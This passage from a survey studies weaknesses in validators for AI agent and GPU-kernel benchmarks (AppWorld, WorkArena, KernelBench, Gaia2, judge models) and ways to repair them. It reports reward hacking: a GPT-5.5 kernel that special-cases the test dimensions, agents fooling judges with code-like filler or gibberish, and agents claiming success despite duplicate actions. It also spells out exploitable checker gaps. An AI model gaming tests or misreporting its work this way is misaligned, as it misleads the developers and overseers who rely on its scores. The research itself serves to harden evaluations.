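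The simple check did well here because it is designed to detect forbidden changes. It uses less information than the benchmark's grader and is worse at detecting other wrong decisions about changing data. The annotators found 53 episodes with a wrong decision of any kind, of which the simple check caught 24 and the grader 40. In most of the episodes the simple check missed, a change was needed, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The check would also pass an agent that said nothing to the customer with the non-refundable ticket.

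## App and form tasks that pass with unrequested changes

Some validators examine only part of what changed, so an agent can do everything the user asked, also make a change that nobody wanted, and still pass. τ-bench's grader, by contrast, compares whole databases.

AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents on simulated everyday apps that they operate through code. In one task, the agent must send a request on the payment app Venmo to each coworker who hasn't paid their share of a work dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) found that a run with four requests, the last a duplicate, passes the same tests.

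### Postcondition and frame condition

A correct run of this task must meet two conditions. The *postcondition* is that the requested changes were made, so every coworker who owes money has a request for the right amount. The *frame condition* is that nothing else changed, which rules out duplicates of a requested record. The run with four requests meets the postcondition but breaks the frame condition.

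The word "frame" comes from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A logical description of an action has to specify what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, and far more is left unchanged. Someone writing a validator has the same difficulty. She can tell from the dinner task which requests should exist, but she has no list of all the messages, songs and files that should stay the same.

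Let *R* be the changes the task requires and *D* the changes the agent made, ignoring details such as record numbers and timestamps. The postcondition holds when *D* contains all of *R*, and the frame condition holds when *D* contains nothing else, so both hold only when *D* = *R*. *D* and *R* have to be *multisets*, collections where repeats count, because {a, b, c, c} and {a, b, c} are equal as ordinary sets, and comparing them would miss the duplicate.

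### How matching by receiver hides the duplicate

AppWorld's tests partly check that a run made no unrequested changes. They check which database tables changed, and they fail a run that edits or deletes an existing request. The duplicate request passes because it is a new row in a table that was supposed to gain rows.

Another test compares the new requests with the expected shares. It puts the requests in a dictionary, a data structure with one value per key, using the receiver as the key and the amount as the value. With invented names and amounts, the faulty run looks like this:

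```
requests sent:  Ana 30, Ben 30, Carla 25, Carla 25
dictionary:     {Ana: 30, Ben: 30, Carla: 25}
expected:       {Ana: 30, Ben: 30, Carla: 25}
```

Both requests to Carla have the same key, so they share one dictionary entry. The dictionary is the same after four requests as after three, and no test counts the requests.

A dictionary is otherwise a sensible choice because the agent may send the requests in any order, but it might hide more than exact duplicates. If the test keeps the last request for each receiver, an agent could ask Carla for 250, then for 25, and still match the expected shares. Abrich's audit did not include that case.

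AppWorld has the same gap in a task where the agent adds songs to a queue. The test compares the songs as sets, so adding a song twice doesn't change the result.

### Editing correct runs

Abrich found these gaps by applying mutation testing to whole runs. The mutants are copies of a correct run with one deliberate edit:

1. Run the benchmark's reference solution and confirm that the validator passes it.
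2. Make one edit, such as dropping the last write (an action that changes stored data), changing a value, or repeating the last write.
3. Carry out the edited run from a fresh starting state, using only the actions available to an agent.
4. Inspect the resulting data with a separate program.
5. Ask the validator for its verdict.

The fourth step is necessary because an edit doesn't always make the result wrong. Liking a song twice may still leave only one like. When Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks, 39 runs passed, but in 33 of these the repeated call added no write to the database. Counting all 39 as false passes would have exaggerated the problem. The separate program counted writes without comparing values, so Abrich leaves the 33 unconfirmed instead of calling them correct.

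The audit also covered WorkArena, in which agents use a web browser to operate ServiceNow, a platform for running office services. In its form tasks, the agent creates a record, such as an incident report, by filling in between 1 and 26 fields. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes a validator that looks up the new record in the database and checks that its values are as expected. The extra change in these runs was a value in a field that the task didn't mention.

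| Edit | Benchmark | Runs | Rejected | Passed, not shown to be wrong | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

The nine WorkArena runs that passed despite missing work each left out a field that already defaulted to the requested value, so the saved record was still correct. Such runs are equivalent mutants, meaning that the change doesn't affect the result. The checker rejected every run in which an omission or wrong value made the record incorrect.

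A further test gave each validator a correct run of a slightly different task, such as one with another amount or recipient. The validators rejected all 118 of these runs, so they check the requested values as well as the format. But a validator that checks requested content carefully may still miss content that nobody requested.

Repeating the last write added data in five of the 16 kinds of AppWorld task. The tests rejected the repeat in three of those five, including one that involved sending text messages, so some of AppWorld's tests already detect this kind of duplicate. The tests accepted the repeat in the other two, the dinner task and the song task. The six false passes come from three versions of each.

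Omission edits alone would have missed both gaps. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used omissions to find out which official verdicts they could trust as labels. For τ²-bench, they took an agent's run, the same run without its last database change, and an empty run. Neither edit adds anything, so a validator could judge both correctly and still accept a duplicate.

### A warning flag that disappears with the page

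WorkArena includes a check for changes to fields outside the task. When a form opens, a script starts monitoring all of those fields and sets a flag in the page if one changes. The validator gives a reward of 0 if it finds the flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. The validator then checks only the requested fields of the saved record.

Abrich tested whether tasks pass with unrequested changes by comparing pairs of runs, one that filled only the requested fields and one that also filled an extra field. The validator, called once after submission, passed both runs in all 36 completed pairs. The database contained the extra value after each run that filled the extra field.

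An agent may face more frequent checks in practice. BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena, calls the validator after every step, so there is a check between filling the last field and submitting the form unless the agent does both in a single step. Abrich therefore repeated the experiment on the same 12 extra fields with a check after each field.

| Extra field | When the run filled it | Runs | Verdict |
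|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | first | 12 | fail |
| Drop-down list | last | 4 | fail |
| Text, or a link to another record | last | 8 | pass |
| None | never | 12 | pass |

This is probably because browsers report changes at different times for different fields. A drop-down list reports a change as soon as the user picks an option, but a text field reports one only when the user leaves it. If the run fills a text field first, moving to the next field sets the flag, and the next check finds it. If the text field comes last, the user leaves it only by clicking the submit button, and the new page clears the flag before the validator can read it.

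Readings of the flag just before submission support this explanation. When the extra field was filled last, the flag was set for all four drop-down lists and for none of the eight other fields. The explanation is incomplete, though. In two runs with the incident form's "category" field, the flag was still set after submission and the validator rejected the run, for reasons Abrich doesn't know.

The verdict can thus depend on the order in which an agent fills in a form, even when the saved records are identical.

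### What the counts can support

The 36 false passes came from 12 fields, each tested three times, on two of the four forms in the audit. Another 48 pairs of runs produced no usable result. In 27 of them, WorkArena assigned a new serial number to each copy of a hardware task, so the two runs had different expected records. In the other 21, the form hid or locked the extra field.

An earlier version of the audit wrongly counted nine of the hardware tasks as false passes. Abrich's harness had overwritten the serial number that the validator expected, so the validator was comparing the saved record with the wrong answer. No automatic check caught this, and Abrich found it later by reading the code.

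Abrich wrote all the edits by hand after reading the validators' source code. The results show that the gaps exist, but not how common they are or how often agents would run into them. The difference between omissions and extra changes is also partly due to where Abrich looked. Different versions of a task nearly always got the same verdict, so the six duplicates are closer to two findings than to six.

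Abrich cites an August 2026 preprint by Sun that gives some independent support for the contrast. Sun altered correct final states in τ²-bench, AppWorld and ToolSandbox, and the official validators rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all in ToolSandbox, and all changed data outside the task.

### Repairs, and whether correct runs still pass

AppWorld needed one extra assertion for each affected kind of task. The assertion for the dinner task requires exactly one new request per coworker who still owes money, and the one for the song queue requires the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends such counts. The repaired tests rejected all six runs with duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

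Those correct runs all follow the reference solutions, so a stricter test could still reject a correct run that takes another route. To check this, Abrich applied the repaired tests to 17 older runs by Claude and GPT models. The original tests had passed 13 of them, and the new assertions rejected none of the 13. One of those 13, on the song task, had also started playing music the user hadn't asked for. The repaired test still accepts this run because the new assertion counts only songs in the queue.

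Abrich made a copy of the WorkArena validator that also stores the flag in the browser, outside the page. This copy rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct runs. Comparing the untouched fields of the saved record with their defaults would make the flag unnecessary, but nobody has tested this.

### Comparing everything that changed

A count assertion covers one kind of extra change in one kind of task. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a benchmark that checks the frame condition for every task. The benchmark copies all the tables before and after a run and lists every row the agent added, deleted or changed. The task's author writes assertions about this list, each with an expected count.

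One task asks the agent to delete a misfiled copy of a document and to tag the correctly filed copy "Latin_America". It has two assertions:

- The agent deleted exactly one matching file from the top folder.
- The agent changed exactly one matching file, which now has the tag.

The benchmark then checks for changes that no assertion accounts for. If there are any, the task scores 0, even if the agent satisfied eight of ten assertions and the extra change was deleting one unrelated file. In the dinner task, an assertion that requires exactly one request to Carla would fail because there are two.

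Some fields, such as the time of the last update, change in every run. The benchmark ignores a reviewed list of fields for each task, so a harmful change to one of those fields would go unnoticed. An assertion may also mention only a few of a new record's fields. If the checker then treats the whole new record as expected, it would accept a form with an extra field filled in.

τ-bench's comparison of complete databases doesn't have that weakness, but it needs one correct final state. If a user asks for any free meeting room on Tuesday, several final states are correct. Assertions can allow for this, at the cost of more work for the author of each task.

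*Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, the benchmark of computer tasks from the first section, shows that a broader comparison can catch many changes that final validators miss. Its mutation test altered a value partway through a workflow and ran it again. The final validators caught 823 of the alterations, while differences in the final outputs or in the data the run wrote revealed 6,394. Another 5,929 produced no signal, though some of these may have been harmless.

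Separate checks also make it easier to see what went wrong. *EnvOS* (2026) tests computer-use agents with one check for the requested state, one for exactly one committed change, and one for damage to other records. In its mutation test, only the check for exactly one change failed when a second active row with the same label was added, and only the check for damage failed when the booking slot in another record was altered. The checks accepted the test's correct runs, including one whose final report used different capitals and spacing.

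Comparing the first and last states still can't detect a change that the agent reverses. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the final balance may be right, but the customer was overcharged until the refund. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) therefore grades agents against a record of every action that took effect, including those the agent later undid.

### How agents come to repeat an action

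If a service doesn't answer in time, an agent can't tell whether the request failed or only the reply got lost, so it has reason to send the request again. Li created such faults in six simulated services, including billing and email, and told the agents to perform every action exactly once.

When the first request had taken effect and a quick lookup could confirm it, the strongest models sent a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still pending, they sent one in 56%. The agent looked for the charge, found none, and sent the request again, and both went through.

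More careful checking can't solve this, because until a request arrives, the agent can't tell whether it is slow or lost. An agent that resends lost requests will also resend any that are slow enough, unless it knows the longest possible delay. The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a code that the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once, however often it arrives. When every service accepted these keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

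The agents' reports were little help in finding the duplicates, because the agent reported completing the task in 90% of the episodes that had one.

These rates describe episodes with planted faults, so they don't show how often duplicates occur in normal use. AppWorld's published runs from 2024 give a little evidence about that. Of the 249 runs that created a payment request, 29 made the same call twice, and 6 of those left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed, most for other reasons, so Abrich found no actual run that passed undeservedly because of this gap. The published runs also come from different tasks than the two with the missing count.

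### The reward for a duplicate

The dinner task appears in three versions among the 90 tasks of AppWorld's training set. Three recent methods each train on 90 AppWorld tasks, apparently this set, and compute their rewards from the test results in different ways:

- *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if every test passes.
- *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the share of tests that pass.
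- *ProCredit* (2026) also runs the tests partway through an attempt and gives credit for progress.

A run with three requests and a run with a duplicate fourth both pass all four tests, so they earn the same reward under each method. Giving credit for progress doesn't help, because the duplicate changes no test result. Training on this reward therefore neither corrects the mistake nor encourages it.

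A habit that causes duplicates could still become more common if it helped in some other way. For example, an agent that learns to resend a request whenever the reply is unclear would complete more tasks than one that gives up, and these tests would never penalise the extra requests.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* includes the song task in the set of tasks it uses to choose among saved versions of a model. A version that adds songs twice would score as well on that task as one that adds them once.

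WorkArena's form tasks have also been used to train agents. Abrich reports that Vattikonda and colleagues trained agents on 24 WorkArena tasks in 2025, including the forms in the audit, but did not state whether the validator ran after every step. Even if it did, an agent that filled in an extra text field as its last step would probably have earned the full reward.

Abrich did not train a model, so the claim about equal rewards is based on the published formulas and the test verdicts. The audit proposes training one model on AppWorld's original tests and another on the repaired ones, with equal computing power, and counting the duplicates each makes.

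## GPU code that passes while computing the wrong result

The validators for the dinner and form tasks missed changes because they didn't compare all the data. Even a validator that compares every number can accept a badly wrong output if it tests the program on unsuitable inputs or allows too large an error. Both problems occur in benchmarks for GPU kernels. A GPU *kernel* (unrelated to Lean's kernel) is a small program that does many calculations at once on a graphics processor. Fast kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so developers have language models write them.

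### How KernelBench checks a kernel

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, set 250 tasks of this kind. Each task gives the model a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and asks for a faster program that computes the same result. The harness runs both programs on five random inputs of a fixed size and compares the outputs number by number. For a correct value *r*, it accepts a value *c* if

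*|c − r| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 · |r|*

The first 0.01 is the absolute tolerance and the second is the relative tolerance. For a correct value of 50, the check accepts anything from 49.49 to 50.51. For a correct value close to zero, the relative tolerance adds almost nothing, so the check accepts anything within about 0.01 of it.

### An all-zero answer that passes

*Softmax*, a common operation in AI models, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. One KernelBench task applies it to 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu et al., 2026) points out that the checker's tolerance is about 4,000 times larger than this, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

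No random draw of inputs can expose the faulty kernel, because the inputs all lie between 0 and 1. Even in the most extreme case, a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, the largest share is only about 0.000007. A kernel that returned 0.009 everywhere would also pass, although its "shares" would add up to more than 3,500. The numerical test checks little more than that the output has the right shape and contains no value far from zero, so it is almost a format-only check.

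The same fault is easy to detect if the task asks for the logarithm of each share. The logarithm of 0.0000025 is about −12.9, so an output of zeros is wrong by 12.9 and fails.

A much stricter tolerance would not fix the softmax task. According to the programmer drisspg (2025), PyTorch's testing tool allows an absolute error of 0.00001 by default for ordinary 32-bit numbers. That is a thousand times stricter than KernelBench, but still larger than the largest possible share with the task's current inputs, so the zeros would pass. Changing the input does fix the task. If one number in the list is 20 and the rest are 0, the correct share for that number is above 0.99, and a kernel that returns 0 there fails under any of these tolerances.

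The tasks were probably smaller at first. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by the benchmark's developers, enlarged many of them because some kernels finished so quickly that most of the measured time was startup. A version of the log-softmax task on a Sakana AI leaderboard has rows of 16,384 numbers. Softmax values over a row that long average 0.00006, so an all-zero output would almost certainly have passed at that size too.

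### Why more random inputs do not help

Ouyang and colleagues defended the choice of five inputs by testing 100 generated kernels with 5 random inputs and with 100. The extra inputs didn't change whether any kernel passed. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 returned wrong values every time, and the rest crashed, didn't compile or returned the wrong shape.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelMutate*, found much the same with 838 published kernels from three collections of generated code. Five random inputs exposed a failure in 177 of the kernels, and 32 random inputs exposed one in 179. But these experiments show only that testing on a few random inputs usually gives the same result as testing on many from the same distribution. If no input in the distribution can expose an error, drawing more won't reveal it.

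The *ReLU* operation replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. KernelBench's ReLU task uses only inputs between 0 and 1, so the correct output is always identical to the input. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 exploited this with a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the benchmark's dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216. The kernel passed, and its measured speed was 374 times that of PyTorch, the largest speedup in the study.

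The kernel ran a proper ReLU for any other dimensions, so testing it at other sizes would not have exposed the shortcut, but reversing the sign of the inputs did. Testing only negative inputs would leave a different gap, because the correct output would be 0 everywhere and a kernel that always returned zeros would pass. Zhu and colleagues use ReLU to illustrate the item in their checklist that requires test inputs to affect the output. They estimate that KernelBench's weak tests overstate the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

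KernelBench also measures speed. A kernel that skips the calculation runs faster than one that performs it, so it gets the better score if both pass.

Some kernels rely on the narrow inputs without being shortcuts. In another task, GPT-5.5 computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula is mathematically correct, but subtracting two nearly equal numbers can lose most of their accurate digits. With the standard inputs, the error was below 0.0001. It rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 3, and to 0.089 when they multiplied them by 0.01.

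For a few tasks, no choice of inputs would expose a kernel that skips the computation. One task replaces every positive value with 0 and then raises every negative value to 0, so a kernel that always returns zeros is correct. Zhang and colleagues excluded this task and two others like it. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had earlier removed 45 of the 250 tasks, including some whose answer didn't depend on the input.

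The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes kernels that passed without computing anything. The harness had left the reference answer in GPU memory, and the empty kernels' output occupied the same memory. Such a kernel can pass on any input unless the harness clears that memory first.

### Measuring the check with mutants

Each of these discoveries suggests a repair, but none shows how many other faults the check misses. Du and colleagues estimated this with mutation testing. Many of PyTorch's own kernels come from closed libraries, with no source code available to mutate, so the researchers had a language model write a program for each task. They kept 188 programs that matched the reference and applied fixed rules to make small errors in them.

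| Step | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Made by the rules | 10,303 |
| Did not compile | 1,594 |
| Duplicated another mutant or the original | 456 |
| No valid input found that exposes them | 869 |
| Proven detectable | 7,384 |
| Accepted by KernelBench's check | 1,248 |

The check therefore missed 1,248 of 7,384 detectable mutants, or 16.9%. A mutant counts as detectable only if the researchers found a *witness*, an input on which the mutant fails and the original program passes. Requiring the original to pass ensures that the input is a fair test.

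The 869 mutants without a witness may include equivalent mutants, such as one that only changes which part of the GPU does which work. Others may have a real fault that comparing outputs can't reveal, such as writing outside an array into memory that nothing else uses. Counting all of them would raise the miss rate to 25.7%. It would also make the score hard to interpret, because a set of inputs that caught every detectable mutant would still appear to miss 10.5%.

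This denominator depends on how hard the researchers searched for inputs that expose mutants. Inputs written by a language model exposed 431 mutants that had survived every earlier test, so further searching might expose more. Even so, excluding only mutants that survive such a search is safer than the approach in Inozemtseva and Holmes's study of coverage, which excluded every mutant that the existing tests missed.

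The miss rate varies widely by type of fault.

| Type | Example | Detectable mutants | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a plus becomes a minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | the program reads a row as a column | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | the last of two equal maxima wins, not the first | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | the program skips the last, incomplete block | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | threads no longer wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
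| Precision | the program stores 32-bit results in 16 bits | 271 | 78.6% |

The tests miss boundary faults because their input sizes divide evenly into blocks. Suppose a kernel processes numbers in blocks of 256, and a mutant rounds the number of blocks down instead of up. The softmax task has exactly 1,536 blocks, so the rounding makes no difference. If the input had one more number, the mutant would never process it.

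The figure for precision faults comes mostly from one rule, which stores results in 16 bits. KernelBench missed 169 of the 183 mutants this rule made, and about half of the other precision mutants. Rounding to 16 bits usually changes a number by less than 0.05%, well within the benchmark's 1% tolerance, so these mutants exceed it only on unusual inputs. Whether such a kernel is acceptable depends on the application.

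The miss rate also varied widely between tasks. The check missed less than 10% of the detectable mutants in half of the tasks, but 40% to 73% in the worst ones.

Du and colleagues repeated the measurement on 48 complete neural networks and found that the check missed at least 17.3% of detectable mutants. An early error has to pass through all the later layers before it can affect the output. In VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, 90% of the mutants survived, compared with 11% in ResNet-18. Both percentages include mutants that nobody has shown to be detectable.

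### What each part of a repair contributes

KernelBench-Verified, the hardened version by Zhang and colleagues, tests each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. It also reduces the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001. GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 on the original benchmark to 0.88, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Much of the drop came from a third change, the use of a faster PyTorch setting as the baseline, so the drop doesn't show how many wrong kernels the new tests catch.

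Du and colleagues had recorded which inputs expose which mutants, so they could score any set of inputs. On a larger pool of 8,215 mutants that included the complete networks, KernelBench-Verified caught 8.5 percentage points more than the original check. The three new sets of inputs contributed 4.0 points, and the stricter tolerance, which changed only one number, contributed 4.5. If some mutants fail under either change alone, though, the split depends on which change one counts first.

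The repair multiplies the inputs but doesn't change how many there are, so these tests can't expose a mutant that fails only on an incomplete block. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed because writing a kernel for one particular size is a normal way to make it fast. If the kernel will only process 393,216 numbers, a mutant that fails on 393,217 does no harm. A benchmark has to specify which sizes a kernel must support before it can count such a mutant as wrong.

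By the arithmetic above, the all-zero softmax would also pass KernelBench-Verified. Even with the inputs multiplied by 3, no share can exceed about 0.00005, which is well within the tolerance of 0.001.

### Choosing inputs by the mutants they expose

Du and colleagues used the same record to choose better inputs. For each task, they first picked the input that exposed the most mutants, then the one that exposed the most of the remaining mutants, and so on. To test whether inputs chosen this way expose other faults, they chose inputs using half of each task's mutants and scored them on the other half.

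| Inputs per task | All detectable mutants caught | Held-out mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

The middle column partly reflects how the pool was defined, since every mutant in it had at least one input that exposed it. The held-out column is better evidence. There, two chosen inputs still caught 94.8% of mutants, about 12 percentage points more than five random inputs.

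A good pair usually consisted of one ordinary random input and one designed for the task, such as the softmax list with a single large number. The random input is still necessary because, when most of the numbers are 0, a program that reads the wrong position usually finds another 0 and returns the right answer. Ninety of the mutants failed only on ordinary random inputs.

The held-out mutants came from the same tasks and rules as the others, so they don't show how well the inputs would detect an unfamiliar kind of fault. Li and colleagues held out whole tasks instead. They ranked test conditions by how well the conditions had exposed each type of fault in other tasks, then looked at 75 mutants that had survived five random inputs. For 48 of these (64%), the recommended conditions included one known to expose the mutant. The researchers compared stored results rather than running new tests,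 and for seven of the other mutants the records were too incomplete to show whether any recommended condition would have exposed them.

Knowing which types of fault existing tests miss also helps in writing new ones. Du and colleagues asked a language model for inputs that would expose 1,154 mutants the official check had missed. When the model was warned only that tests may miss subtle bugs, its inputs exposed 42.9% of them. When it was given the list of fault types and the safe range of values, they exposed 61.0%, though it also had more attempts. When it was shown examples of the mutated code, they exposed 57.3%, perhaps because the model concentrated on those examples.

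### How strict a check can be

If harsher inputs expose more faults, a developer might use the most extreme ones the GPU can process. The difficulty is that two correct kernels can give different answers. Near 100 million, 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect, and the order of a calculation matters:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) - 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
```

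A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and each kernel may combine them in a different order, which affects rounding. If all the numbers have the same sign, the sum is large and the relative tolerance allows for rounding errors. If the signs are mixed, large numbers can cancel and leave a sum near zero, where the tolerance is only about 0.01, but the rounding errors still grow with the size of the numbers. Du and colleagues found that, for a sum of 4,096 products, multiplying mixed-sign inputs by 300 was enough to make a correct kernel fail.

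Du and colleagues also tested a fuzzing recipe published by Dipankar Sarkar, which draws inputs with sizes spanning a factor of a million. It caught 86.2% of the mutants but rejected correct kernels 107 times. Sarkar had released no code, so they rebuilt the recipe from the paper, and the original may behave differently. They had already misjudged another checker in an early version of their audit, when they guessed that KernelBench-Verified used much larger inputs than it does and wrongly concluded that it rejected correct kernels.

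Their remedy is to run the correct program on every new input first and discard any input it fails. This check is a known-answer control for each input rather than for the whole validator. The check is also why each mutant's witness had to be an input that the original program passes.

A stricter tolerance has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.001 because they expected ordinary rounding errors of up to about 0.0006, and they warn that 0.0001 would bias which kernels pass. Some users accept lower precision for more speed. PyTorch's documentation recommends a faster mode called TF32 for networks that don't need full precision, although multiplying by the identity matrix in this mode can change the input slightly.

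Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, observes that developers usually pick tolerances by hand, copy them from test to test and rarely revisit them. He proposes measuring a correct kernel's error and using it to set the tolerance.

For two of the complete networks in KernelBench, no tolerance near the official one works. Du and colleagues ran one reference program in 32-bit and 64-bit precision and found differences of up to 0.74. An exactly correct kernel could fail because the reference output it has to match is inaccurate. KernelBench-Verified still includes both tasks.

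### Wrong kernels among those that models wrote

Mutants show what a check can miss, but not how often language models make such errors. Li and colleagues' 838 published kernels offer some evidence. A check using five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.0001 accepted 548 of them. Broader tests found a failure in 498 of the 548, but 362 of these failed only on 16-bit numbers, nearly all because they would not run. Their developers had not necessarily promised 16-bit support. The other 136 kernels, about 25% of those accepted, failed on ordinary 32-bit numbers.

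Even some of the 136 may not be wrong in a way that matters. One kernel added a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so its output differed from the reference only for extremely small inputs. Another computed ReLU correctly but overwrote its input, which breaks the frame condition and could affect any later step that uses the original numbers. The random inputs could not expose this because they contained no negative numbers.

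Li and colleagues also ran their tests on 26 kernels, 16 labelled correct and 10 labelled faulty. The fullest set of tests flagged 7 of the correct kernels, always on inputs close to the largest number the format can store. The records didn't contain enough detail to show whether these were false rejections. Every method they compared caught all 10 faulty kernels, and testing with just five random inputs did so without flagging any correct ones. A developer who relied on those 10 faults would have concluded that this simplest check was the best.

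One of the published kernels passed all 24 scored tests because the program never ran it. The program defined the kernel but called PyTorch's standard functions instead, so the check compared PyTorch with itself. When Li and colleagues connected the unused kernel, it returned an output with three dimensions where the next layer needed four.

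## Checkers written or run by language models

A GPU checker compares numbers, so a developer can improve it with better inputs or a tighter tolerance. This doesn't work for emails, because many different wordings are equally good. Developers also rarely have time to write a careful validator for each of thousands of tasks. A language model could help with both problems by judging the content or writing the code that checks it.

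### Exact checks with a judge for the wording

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, describe a benchmark of 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone with email, messaging, calendar and other apps. Each task has a list of reference actions that change data, such as sending an email. The agent can look up as much as it likes, since the validator examines only the actions that change data:

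1. The agent must have used each data-changing tool exactly as often as the reference does.
2. Every reference action needs a matching action by the agent. Fields with a single right value, such as the ID of the email to answer, must be identical. For free text, such as the body of the reply, a judge model sees the task and both versions and decides whether they are equivalent.
3. Actions that depend on others must come after them. If the task sets a time, the action must fall between 5 seconds before it and 25 seconds after.

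The count in step 1 would reject the duplicate payment request that AppWorld's tests accepted. Because the validator compares actions instead of final states, it also detects a change that the agent later reverses. This strictness can cause false rejections. For example, a run fails if the agent sends the same text as the reference through a different app, even if the user wouldn't mind.

Froger and colleagues tested the validator by altering the reference actions in ways that they knew should pass or fail. For example, swapping two independent actions should still pass, but replacing the email ID should fail. They point out that these tests catch only the errors someone anticipated, and that the altered runs may not resemble what agents do. So they also labelled 450 real runs by hand and compared the validator with a judge model that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt.

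| Validator | Agrees with the labels | Passed runs that were correct | Correct runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Exact checks plus judge | 98% | 99% | 95% |

By these figures, the judge alone passed about a third of the failed runs, while the combined validator passed less than 1%. Both used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the improvement came from giving the judge narrower questions and checking the rest with ordinary code.

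### Outputs that mislead the judge

An early version of this validator failed when Froger and colleagues used it as a reward. The problem arose in search tasks, such as finding the contact with whom the user has the most calendar events. In these tasks, the agent changes data only by sending the message that gives its answer, so the exact checks have almost nothing to compare and the verdict depends on the judge. The agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complex code-like text that contained no answer, and the judge accepted it.

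Froger and colleagues gave the judge a second question, identical for every task, about the style of the message. They report that this stopped the behaviour and prevented further reward hacking in later experiments, but give no figures. A style check can work here because the misleading messages looked nothing like normal replies. It would not catch a wrong name in an ordinary sentence, so the judge still needs the original question to detect such errors.

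### Rules and judges in mathematics

A judge's behaviour during training is easier to measure in mathematics, because each problem has a reference answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first tested validators that compare answers using hand-written rules. More than 99% of the answers the validators accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. For example, a rule may not recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. False rejections were more common with stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

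To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that applies the rules first and sends only the answers the rules reject to a judge model. An answer passes if it satisfies either check, which reduces false rejections but also rewards any nonsense the judge accepts. Gaia2 instead requires an agent to satisfy both the exact checks and the judge, which reduces false passes.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the rules alone and with two hybrids that combined rules with a model judge. The judge in one hybrid was a general 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the judge in the other was the same model after fine-tuning to check answers.

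| Validator during training | Best average score on mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0 |
| Rules plus general model | 57.3 |
| Rules plus fine-tuned model | 55.6 |

At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training questions to estimate the true reward. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward and this estimate diverged after about 450 steps. The training reward rose sharply, GPT-4o's estimate later fell steeply, and training eventually collapsed. Most of the answers that exploited the judge were a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text.

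Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers. Among answers the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of those it accepted were correct. A developer using this test to choose between the two judges would have picked the fine-tuned one, which failed in training.

Huang and colleagues then gave various judges 13 kinds of deliberately bad answers, including empty symbols, gibberish and text that asserts its own correctness. The general model accepted more than a fifth of the answers in several categories, although the model trained against it had not exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model in training was too weak to find those flaws. If so, one training run without exploitation is poor evidence that a judge will be safe with a stronger model.

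The current version of the study adds a training run with xVerify-3B, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It had accepted at most 1.1% of the bad answers in each of the six main categories. During training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate and there was no collapse. Huang and colleagues recommend judges of this kind because written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chance to influence the verdict. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and xVerify was trained differently from the other judges.

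*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) identifies which of a judge's flaws a model exploits when trained against that judge, so that developers can screen judges before training.

Judges also make mistakes when no model is training against them. For the Veritas project, Zhang and colleagues audited MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark that uses one judge model for all its tasks. In 72 of 500 tasks, the judge changed its verdict when given the same input again. In 47, it rejected a correct paraphrase, although the main reason to use a judge instead of exact text matching is to accept different wordings.

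### Generated checks that test consistency

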